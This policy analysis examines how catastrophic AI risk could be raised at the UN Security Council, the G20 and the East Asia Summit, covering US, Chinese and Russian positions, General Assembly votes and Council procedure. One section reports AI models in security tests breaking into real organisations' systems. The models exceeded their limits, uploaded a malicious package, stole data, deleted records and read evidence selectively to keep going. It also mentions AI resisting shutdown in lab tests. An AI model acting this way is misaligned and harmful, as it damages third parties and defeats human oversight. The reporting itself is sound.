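# Raising catastrophic AI risk at the UN Security Council, the G20 and the East Asia Summit

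## The three forums and the risks in question

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The United States, China and Russia have few standing forums in which they could discuss it together. These include the United Nations (UN) Security Council, the Group of Twenty (G20) and the East Asia Summit. The forums differ in purpose, membership and legal weight, but in each, any one of the three powers can ordinarily block a joint text.

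### Four routes to catastrophe

Misuse is the risk governments know best from other technologies. A person or group uses an AI system to do damage they could not otherwise do, such as making a biological weapon or disabling a power grid. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, warned in its preliminary report that advanced systems may let novices do harm in fields from cyberattack to biotechnology. Companies already see attempts at misuse, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes biological misuse among its seven categories of harm.

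An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails, or that people set up wrongly, in a place where many lives depend on it. Military use covers AI in weapons, targeting and command. One danger is that machines may act too fast for commanders to halt an escalation. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

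The panel itself used the word "catastrophic" to describe what may happen if AI capabilities keep advancing faster than the methods for managing risk. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no government has to accept the report. But they include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, and the report represents a broad consensus among the members, though none of them has to endorse every point. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

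Until the summer of 2026, a diplomat who raised loss of control had mostly laboratory results to point to. In September of that year Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In these tests, a model is given a fictional scenario and a target machine, from which it must retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

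Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

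Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it revised that view and also faulted the models for reading the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on and for pursuing a narrow task recklessly. Its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points within the episode, adding clearer signs that the systems were real, but the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A second model stopped on its own once it had worked out that its surroundings were real, but it went on attacking in most re-runs, so it may have stopped by luck.

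Nobody died, and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. The case is useful because it shows in detail how an ordinary human mistake during safety testing led to a system continuing for hours when it should have stopped. The problem was not limited to one developer. In its first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic noted that OpenAI had reported on 21 July that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

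### Why these three governments

Two of the three powers, the United States and China, host nearly all of the AI industry. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and all others together 13. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is even more concentrated. Companies in the two countries develop almost all of the leading models, UN News (2026) reported. The computing figures are estimates that cover only publicly known clusters, and they count machines by location, though the users may be elsewhere. Even a large error in them would not change the ranking of the United States, China and the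 rest of the world.

Private firms made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. The US and Chinese governments therefore matter mainly because they have legal power over those firms, and only secondarily because they build AI themselves.

Any computing power Russia has falls within the last tenth, and its models are among the 13. It matters because it has a veto in the Security Council and, with the United States, one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world. An understanding about AI in nuclear command would achieve little without Russia. A sponsor who wins over the two AI leaders but neglects Russia may still see the text fail.

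### How each forum works

The Security Council was created with the UN in 1945, and the UN Charter gives it primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and ten other states serve two-year terms. According to UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026), Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe will replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia on 1 January 2027, while Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay for another year. The presidency, which carries the most say over the agenda, passes to a different member each month. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. Procedural decisions, on how the Council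 conducts its business, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. The Council can also issue a presidential statement, a formal text that all fifteen members agree to and the president reads out. According to Reuters (2026), the Council is the only UN body that can make legally binding decisions, such as imposing sanctions.

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers. National leaders have also met since 2008. It has no charter or permanent staff. Its members are nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. The presidency changes every year, and the United States holds it in 2026 and Britain in 2027. Leaders adopt their declaration without a vote, provided no member objects, and it is a political promise that is not legally binding.

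Both the membership and the consensus rule have come under strain. In *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in December 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the G20 during the American presidency and that Poland would join the meetings. At the end of October 2026, South Africa was still not on the list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Most members object to the exclusion, Kostina (2026) reported in *Прошли демаршем* for the Russian newspaper Izvestia. South Africa remains a member, and the G20 has no procedure for expelling one.

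The dispute also bears on what consensus means. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, took this to show that a state does not gain a veto by staying away. Rubio complained that the South African hosts had routinely ignored American objections. On either account, consensus meant agreement among the governments present, and the host has considerable influence over which governments those are.

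The East Asia Summit is an annual meeting of leaders for dialogue on strategic, political and economic issues. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) hosts and chairs it and sets its terms. It started in 2005 with sixteen countries, and the United States and Russia joined in 2011, according to ASEAN. ASEAN's *EAS Participating Countries* now lists Timor-Leste, which became the nineteenth participant after it joined ASEAN in October 2025. The Philippines chaired the summit of 17 November 2026, and Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) recorded the handover to Singapore for 2027. Members can adopt a leaders' statement, a text on a single subject, by consensus. In 2023 they adopted one on keeping the region a centre of growth, along with a five-year plan of action, according to ASEAN. The chair also issues a chair's statement, a summary in its own name. Leaders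 do not always attend. The United States sent its national security adviser in 2019, and Russia sent its foreign minister in 2022 and 2023.

| | UN Security Council | G20 | East Asia Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | International peace and security | Economic cooperation | Leaders' dialogue on strategic, political and economic issues |
| Members | 15: five permanent (China, France, Russia, UK, US) and ten elected | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. For 2026 the US has left out South Africa and invited Poland | 19: the eleven ASEAN states, Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the US |
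| Chair | A different member each month | US in 2026, UK in 2027 | Philippines in 2026, Singapore in 2027 |
| Decision rule | Nine votes; veto on substance, none on procedure | Consensus | Consensus |
| Main products | Resolutions, presidential statements | Leaders' declaration, ministers' statements | Leaders' statements, chair's statement, plans of action |
| Legal force | Council decisions can bind all UN members | None | None |

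In 2026 the three powers are the only states that belong to all three forums, and the Council's new members in 2027 will not change that. France and Britain are not members of the East Asia Summit. India, Japan, Indonesia, Australia and South Korea belong to that summit and to the G20 but have no seat on the Council. A sponsor that wants to take the subject from one forum to another will therefore need different supporters in each.

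### A speech, an agenda item, an agreed sentence and a binding duty

Summit reports often fail to distinguish between outcomes that differ greatly in weight. A speech commits only the speaker, so a president may warn the G20 about runaway AI without the other leaders agreeing to anything. A chair's statement can carry almost as little weight, since the chair may record that some leaders voiced concern even if no others accepted the point.

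An agenda item is a subject that a forum has scheduled for discussion. It is useful because it obliges governments to prepare a position, but its title matters a great deal. One of the three themes that Rubio announced for the American G20 is "pioneering new technologies and innovation", and he named AI among the forces changing the world economy. AI is therefore on the G20's agenda in 2026, but nothing in that theme puts catastrophic risk on it.

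An agreed sentence is wording that every member with the power to block it has allowed. It creates no legal obligation in the G20 or the East Asia Summit, and a Security Council presidential statement is also a political text. Diplomats value such sentences because they can quote them at the next negotiation, where a government finds it awkward to reject words it has already accepted. How useful a sentence is depends on its content, since governments could accept a line welcoming "safe and trustworthy AI" without conceding that AI might cause mass death.

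Of the three forums, only the Security Council can impose a binding duty, which legally requires states to do or refrain from something. It does so through a decision under the Charter, which any of the five permanent members can veto. A "commitment on AI" that a sponsor reports from the G20 in Miami or the East Asia Summit in Manila is, at most, agreed wording that does not legally bind states.

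### The case for raising it, and the main doubt

Harm from AI crosses borders easily. Anyone in the world could have installed the package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. If one of the fifteen systems had belonged to a defence ministry in Beijing or Moscow, officials there would have seen software from an American company inside their network and would have had to guess the intent behind it. Governments are less likely to misjudge the intent if they have discussed such a case beforehand.

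Competition is another argument for coordination. A government may fear that restraining its own companies will give a rival the lead, and the rival's government reasons the same way. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argued that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom. It also noted that developers currently set their own danger thresholds, with no standard outside check. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI. Such support commits a company to little while no scheme exists, but it weakens the objection that industry would never accept one.

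Delay also carries risks. The panel described a dilemma in which governments want firm evidence before they act, but that evidence may arrive too late to be useful. Meanwhile, the talks are splitting into camps. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI executives joined the leaders of the G7, which includes neither China nor Russia, how an American initiative on chip supply chains grew to 24 signatories, and how 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, as China had proposed. As each side sets up its own forums, those that already include the United States, China and Russia become more valuable.

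The main doubt is that talk among rivals changes nothing, and there is good evidence for it. Divisions over Ukraine and Gaza have repeatedly deadlocked the Security Council. Sidiropoulos reports that a review of the G20's first twenty years found that members failed to carry out their commitments when they faced no immediate crisis. Catastrophic AI risk is not yet that kind of crisis, since most of the harm lies in the future. Some of the experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarised complained that even the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, had stayed abstract. A vague sentence might even do harm if it let governments say they had dealt with the matter.

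The review's finding implies that the G20 can act when its members believe they face a crisis. Optimists and sceptics differ mainly on whether the three powers will see AI that way before a disaster or only after one. Sidiropoulos argues that the G20 should spend less effort negotiating language and more pushing for concrete agreements in global institutions. That advice is hard to follow for AI because the institutions barely exist. Even the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

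## What the United States, China and Russia each say and want

The United States, China and Russia have had several chances to say whether they see AI as an emerging crisis. The Security Council debated AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, has also voted on several non-binding AI texts. These votes are better evidence of each government's position than speeches its own diplomats wrote, because a vote forces it to accept or refuse somebody else's words.

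### The United States

In July 2023 the American speaker, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, told the UN Security Council that AI could "compound threats and intensify conflicts". According to the Council's official record, the dangers he listed were disinformation, bias, cyber operations and human rights abuses. He did not mention loss of control. He came closest when he described a US-proposed declaration on military AI, which would keep the systems accountable to a human chain of command and have states take steps against accidents. He also welcomed more discussion in the Council of "when and how to take action" against governments or others that misuse AI to undermine peace. The Biden administration thus accepted that the Council might one day act, at least on misuse.

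The United States used its Security Council presidency in December 2024 to hold a meeting on AI, chaired by Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The Trump administration took the opposite position at a debate in September 2025. The organisers had asked states to "consider the potential role of the Security Council" in handling AI's opportunities and risks, according to the United Nations transcript service. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the meeting that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

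This refusal extends to very mild proposals. Later that autumn the United States voted against a General Assembly text on military AI whose main practical step was to convene informal exchanges of views among states in Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation saw the text as a first step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". Informal talks control nothing, so Washington was objecting to where the process might lead. Watering down a text may therefore not win American support if the text still sets up a UN process.

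The United States wants to stay ahead in AI and to have other countries build on American technology. In its AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House promised to export American chips, models and software to allies and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, connects the American votes with Trump's call for "global dominance" in AI and with technology executives' claim that even mild international controls would hold them back. The group is a critic of the policy, so its account of the motives deserves some caution, but the administration itself describes AI as a race.

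The administration has nonetheless left two openings. Trump offered the first in his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke in the Council. He announced that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He added that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The idea addresses a gap, since the treaty has never had an inspection system. But Trump did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or how it would tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. A sponsor should find out what Washington has done about the idea since then before relying on it.

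The proposal would use AI to monitor weapons but would not subject AI itself to any checks. It is still useful to a sponsor because it shows an American president proposing international verification against biological misuse, one of the main routes to catastrophe. An American diplomat would find it hard to argue that the danger is imaginary or that governments should not discuss it together.

The second opening is a domestic policy. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to frontier models before release, which implies that officials should examine some models before the public can use them. The previous administration also preferred voluntary measures at home. In 2023 DeLaurentis pointed to voluntary guidelines and a White House meeting with AI companies. The two administrations differed over what international bodies should do, and the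 order does not give other governments anything to inspect.

American diplomats can therefore accept a statement that criminals, terrorists or hostile states may misuse AI to cause mass death, and that each government should know what its own companies are building. They will resist any sentence that gives a UN body the job of following up.

### China

Of the three powers, China spoke most directly about loss of control in the July 2023 debate. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments" and prevent the technology from running away "like a wild horse". He wanted the world to ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences. That request went further than anything the American speaker said that day.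 In July 2026 President Xi Jinping himself spoke about the need to prevent AI risks.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who briefed the same meeting as an invited expert, warned of catastrophic risks to human civilisation. He did not speak for his government, so a sponsor should not quote him as evidence of China's position. But his remarks show that the idea of AI catastrophe is not confined to the West, which may help a sponsor persuade governments that suspect it is.

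China pairs its calls for AI safety with a demand for access to the technology. In the speech about the pause button, Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of seeking technological hegemony, forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. He did not name the United States or mention chips, but Washington had imposed sweeping controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China nine months earlier. If a text mentions catastrophic risk but leaves out access for developing countries, Chinese officials may read it as an attempt to make their disadvantage permanent.

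China wants the UN to have what Zhang called the "central coordinating role". *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China repeated the idea in October 2026 in a document called the Xiong'an Vision, which calls for AI rules centred on the UN and for more open-source cooperation with developing countries. This position appeals to governments left out of other AI governance efforts, which form a majority in the General Assembly. Mills cites a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no representation in seven major AI governance initiatives.

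China says that the UN should lead, yet it has founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which has far fewer members than the UN. Its support for open-source cooperation is also hard to reconcile with the pause button in the same programme. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can halt all the copies. A sponsor could reasonably ask Chinese officials how they would stop a dangerous model that was already on thousands of private computers.

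China refuses outside control over how it regulates AI at home. Zhang said countries should establish systems "in line with their own national conditions", which allows for shared principles but leaves very little room for foreign inspectors.

China has been more flexible about the Council's role than the United States or Russia. In 2021 it hosted an informal Council meeting on emerging technologies, which Zhang described as the first time AI had come to the Council's attention. In 2023 he suggested that the Council could conduct "in-depth studies" of how AI affects conflicts, and a sponsor can cite that as a Chinese proposal. The suggestion covers military use well and accidental escalation fairly well, but applying it to a civilian model that escapes its developer's control would be a stretch.

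### Russia

Russia began by denying that the Council had a reason to meet. Dmitry Polyanskiy, its deputy ambassador, said in July 2023 that the choice of the Council chamber was "not obvious to us" and called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He wanted experts to establish first what the risks were and how large, which he thought would probably take years. He also said that he had put the question to an AI system and that its answer supported Russia's position, but the answer he read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats.

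Other members with no quarrel with the British hosts also questioned whether the Council was the right forum. Brazil thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, and preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion. Ghana said that work on principles should not be left to the Security Council alone. A sponsor who goes to the Council will need to answer this objection, whether or not Russia means it.

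Polyanskiy named forums he considered suitable, including the group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which works under a convention on inhumane weapons. In September 2026 those talks produced a text defining such weapons, which nearly 130 countries accepted as a first step towards possible treaty negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November states promised rules by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blamed the United States and noted that the outcome left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Russia therefore resisted firm commitments even in a forum it had considered suitable. Its complaint about the Council may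 be sincere, but moving the discussion elsewhere would not remove its resistance.

Polyanskiy also said that the main source of danger was the "unscrupulous champions of AI" among the Western states he described as so-called advanced democracies. He accused American intelligence services of interfering in technology companies and tracking users through built-in features of hardware and software. Russia, he said, opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and would not accept rules that one country imposed beyond its borders. Moscow's position on oversight bodies is close to the Trump administration's, but Washington fears that the UN will restrain American companies, while Moscow is worried about American companies and agencies restraining everyone else.

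Russia still took part in the debates. The UN Security Council record of the December 2024 meeting lists its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, as a speaker, and in September 2025 Russia warned the Council that a race in AI could threaten humanity. Russia is far behind in that race and has an obvious interest in deploring it, so the warning does not prove that its position has changed. But Russia can no longer easily maintain that the link between AI and security is artificial, and its diplomats may prefer to describe their concern as a "race" rather than "loss of control".

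Russia made its wishes clearer in November 2026, when it put its own AI resolution to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Aleshin, 2026), published by the state news site Vesti, reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the resolution as the work of states that want a digital future free of dictation by a few countries and corporations. He stressed that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) repeated this message in English for foreign readers. Because both outlets are state media, their reports are a good guide to the message Moscow wants to send but poor evidence of why other countries voted as they did.

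Russia's position leaves modest but specific openings for agreement. In his 2023 speech to the Council, Polyanskiy said that developers should "regularly assess the risks" of AI and take measures to minimise them. He wanted states to take the lead in regulation, after years in which private companies had moved first. He also insisted that no AI system should call into question the moral and intellectual autonomy of human beings. None of this concerns mass death, and Russia's own code of AI ethics, which he praised, creates no legal obligations. But a line asking each state to make its developers assess severe risks would be close to what Polyanskiy has already said.

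### How they have voted

The clearest test of the speeches was the General Assembly's vote on 1 December 2025 on three AI texts from its First Committee, which handles disarmament. The tallies below come from the UN press release *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists the states that voted against each text and, for two of the three, those that abstained.

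| Text | For, against, abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118, 9, 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI and international peace and security | 167, 5, 5 | Against | For, or did not vote | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), an analysis for a Singapore research institute, found that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the nuclear text or abstained. China is not among the nine opponents, so it abstained. In the vote on military AI, China is not listed as either opposing or abstaining.

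The nuclear text deals openly with a catastrophic risk. Mexico proposed it, and it passed in committee by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), expresses concern that malfunctions, intrusions or misleading outputs could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental use of nuclear weapons. It demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own.

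The votes appear to contradict what some of these governments had already promised. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Assembly quoted this promise in its preamble and urged other states to make similar ones. It also took note of a comparable policy that France and Britain share, but both countries voted against the text.

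One explanation is that the American and Chinese promise covers a single decision, while the Assembly's demand covers entire systems, which can include the sensors that detect a missile launch and the networks that carry orders. A government that uses AI to sort warning data can keep the promise and still object to the demand. The resolution also opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and nuclear powers often resist disarmament language of that kind. The vote shows that neither Washington nor Moscow will let the Assembly tell it how to run its nuclear forces, but it is poor evidence that either wants machines to launch missiles.

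Russia's position on this point is the weakest of the five permanent members'. The Assembly took note of affirmations by the other four but none by Russia. A sponsor could ask Russia for one sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons, modelled on the promise the United States and China have already made, and would learn something even from a refusal. The Biden administration made the American promise, so the sponsor should also ask whether the present administration stands by it.

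The other two votes show how far the three countries are from the majority. On autonomous weapons, 164 states backed a text that called for further talks and asked experts to finish drafting the elements of an agreement, with a view to later negotiations. China abstained, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's 2023 statement that autonomous machine killing must not occur. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on military AI in December 2024 but opposed its successor a year later, so its position can change with its president. Russia voted against both.

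Great powers often vote no in the First Committee, so a no vote on an AI text does not necessarily reflect a special fear of AI. The committee put 49 of its 63 texts to a recorded vote that session, on subjects from landmines to outer space. More notably, only Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined the United States and Russia in opposing the text on military AI.

The three powers were closer on civilian AI until recently. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, a US draft on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build AI skills. But Russia's resolution of November 2026 was put to a vote, and passed the Second Committee by 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would confirm the UN as a place where governments discuss how civilian AI can serve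 development. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. EconoTimes did not name China among the opponents.

A Russian-led text has 79 supporters, less than half of the UN's membership. The nuclear resolution won 118 votes, but no nuclear power voted for it. Support at this level can embarrass a government, but it cannot overcome a veto or produce consensus.

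### The obstacles, in order of weight

#### Fear of losing a lead

The biggest obstacle is the belief that restraint will let a rival win. Governments often use competition as an excuse, so the best evidence that they believe this is what they will give up to compete. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 under presidents of both parties, even though American companies lose business as a result. Washington has at times relaxed the controls, however. China used limited speaking time in a debate on AI's dangers to complain about obstruction of its technology.

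The exception also suggests that competition is a real obstacle to agreement. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither side could expect to gain by handing to a machine. They have not agreed on how fast to develop frontier AI, where each believes it could gain a great deal. If competition were merely an excuse for avoiding agreements, one would expect them to have used it in both cases.

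This fear explains Russia's position less well, because Russia has no lead in frontier AI to protect. Its speeches and resolution are about exclusion and dependence. This matters to a sponsor because Russia may welcome a text that slows the leading countries down, which would give those countries a reason to distrust the text.

#### Distrust over verification

A government that wanted to hold back would still need to know that its rivals were doing the same. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a model is a file that a company can copy in minutes and train further in secret. Even the developer may struggle to establish what its model did. Anthropic had access to its own systems and could re-run the model, which a foreign ministry could not do, and it still revised its view of the 2026 break-ins only after a longer investigation.

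The distrust seems genuine, since it is older than frontier AI. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose American secrets without catching cheats. The convention's parties have still not agreed on any such system. Russia also claims that American agencies work through built-in features of hardware and software. It is therefore unlikely to accept a monitoring device or program of American design, whether or not the claim is true. Trump's proposed system "that everyone can trust" would face the same problem.

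The Assembly's nuclear resolution offers some further support. It asked nuclear-armed states only to inform relevant forums about their safeguards, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", yet none of them voted for it. Some may have objected to other passages, so the vote alone is not conclusive.

I rank verification below fear of losing a lead as an obstacle because much of what a sponsor might ask for needs no verification. The United States voted against an exchange of views in Geneva, for example, which would not have needed any. But the two obstacles reinforce each other, since a state that could see what its rival was doing would have less reason to race.

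#### Who writes the rules

China and Russia want rules made in the UN, where developing countries are the majority. The United States wants no central rule-maker and prefers arrangements among countries that use its technology. The vote of November 2026 is good evidence that this dispute is separate from disagreements over military uses or limits on development. Russia's draft excluded military uses and contained no call to stop building anything. Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay still voted against it, though none has a leading AI industry to protect. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had taken place.

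The United States also makes its argument about forums on issues other than AI. At the same committee session, it said that some trade questions belonged in other bodies, including the World Trade Organization, and voted against a text on trade that 134 states supported. The objection therefore looks like a settled view of the Assembly's role, though this view also suits a country that is often outvoted there.

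Russia looks more selective, and seems to support UN rules on AI only where they could not affect its armed forces. It presents itself as the defender of the UN's role in civilian AI, but in 2025 it voted against all three of the General Assembly's texts on AI and weapons.

This dispute matters less than the first two because governments have managed it before. In 2024, the United States and China each let the other's resolution pass the same General Assembly without a vote. A sponsor can avoid much of this trouble by consulting early and leaving existing mandates alone, but those steps will not persuade a government to give up an advantage it thinks is decisive.

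#### Unrelated quarrels

Ukraine, Taiwan and the South China Sea attract the most attention and probably matter least over time, though any of them can ruin a particular meeting. Such disputes also disrupt talks and texts on unrelated subjects. In July 2023 France used part of its speech on AI to condemn disinformation linked to Russia's war against Ukraine, and Russia accused Meta of permitting calls to kill Russians. In November 2026 the United States refused to support a UN text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings that Iran had hosted in Tehran. A text on AI could lose support for similar reasons.

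The dispute over Taiwan has had more serious effects. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nuclear proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. That closed a channel in which officials could have discussed AI and nuclear weapons. That October, leaders at the East Asia Summit failed to agree on a planned declaration amid a dispute over its wording on the South China Sea.

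Yet a month after that failure, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrow question on which both wanted the same answer. They agreed even though the war in Ukraine continued and the dispute over Taiwan was unresolved.

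## Bringing the question to the UN Security Council

Other states have more leverage in the Security Council than they had over Biden and Xi's meeting in Peru, where nobody could have forced the two leaders to discuss nuclear decisions. No permanent member can veto a Council meeting, so a sponsor with nine votes can have the Council discuss catastrophic AI risk even if the three powers object. Getting them to agree on a text afterwards is much harder.

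### Finding a sponsor and a month

The sponsor must be one of the Council's fifteen members, so a campaign group, a research institute or a government outside the Council has to persuade a member to act for it. Under the Council's provisional rules of procedure, the president must call a meeting when any member requests one, whether that member is elected, like Liberia, or permanent, like France.

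The president of the month nevertheless initiates most meetings on broad themes. It plans the programme and can bring in a minister or head of government to preside. Diplomats call the most prominent meeting of the month a signature event. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France each held an AI meeting during their presidencies. An elected member holds the presidency only once or twice in its two-year term, and supporters of many causes compete for the slot. A sponsor should therefore approach a government several months ahead, before its diplomats have settled on a theme.

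The September presidency of the Security Council attracts the most attention because leaders and foreign ministers are in New York for the General Assembly. South Korea held it in 2025 and France held it in 2026.

A state outside the Council can also write to it under Article 35 of the UN Charter about a dispute or situation that might endanger peace. Australia had possible grounds in September 2026, when its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions the incident. It would have been hard to argue that the incident endangered peace. A letter would have been much easier to justify if the agent had come from a rival power's company and entered a defence ministry's network.

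### Agenda rules and the veto

The Security Council begins every formal meeting by adopting an agenda, normally without a vote. The Secretary-General drafts a provisional agenda and the Council's president approves it. South Korea held its 2025 meeting under an existing heading, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough for almost any subject, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (September 2026) found that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a permanent agenda item on AI. A sponsor loses little by using the general heading, since the meeting's title can still name the risk.

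If a member objects to a meeting, the president can put the agenda to a procedural vote, which needs nine votes to pass. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting the United States had requested on Russian troops near Ukraine. The meeting went ahead after ten members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and three abstained. In March 2018 a proposed briefing on human rights in Syria was blocked without a veto because it won only eight votes.

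In a hypothetical example using the Council's 2027 members, Austria, as president, proposes a meeting on AI systems that escape their operators' control. The United States and Russia object, while China, Bahrain, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe abstain. Britain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, France, Latvia, Liberia, Portugal and Trinidad and Tobago support the proposal, giving it nine votes including Austria's. Austria then proposes a resolution asking every state to report serious AI incidents.

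| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the meeting | 9 | 2 (US, Russia) | 4 | The meeting takes place |
| Hold the meeting, after Colombia decides to abstain | 8 | 2 (US, Russia) | 5 | No meeting |
| Adopt the resolution | 14 | 1 (US) | 0 | The US veto defeats it |
| Adopt the resolution, with the three powers abstaining | 12 | 0 | 3 | The resolution passes |

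In a vote on whether to hold a meeting, an abstention by Colombia hurts Austria as much as a vote against. An abstention by the United States on a resolution, however, would be a success for Austria, because only a negative vote from a permanent member counts as a veto. The resolution can pass even if all three powers abstain, as long as nine other members vote for it.

An opponent might argue that holding the meeting is a matter of substance and so open to a veto. The Soviet Union sometimes used this tactic, known as the double veto, in the Council's early years. It has long been out of use, and it would be weak against a proposal only to discuss the issue, because the great powers declared in 1945 that no single member could prevent the Council from considering a dispute or situation brought to its attention.

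### The Secretary-General's power under Article 99

Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General, without a government sponsor, bring to the Council any matter that he or she believes may threaten international peace and security. The Council's president must then call a meeting. António Guterres invoked the article over Gaza in December 2023. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution.

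Secretaries-General rarely invoke Article 99, partly because it carries more weight when used rarely and partly because they need the permanent members' cooperation on everything else the UN does. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation, but it was France that requested the Council's meeting on AI that month.

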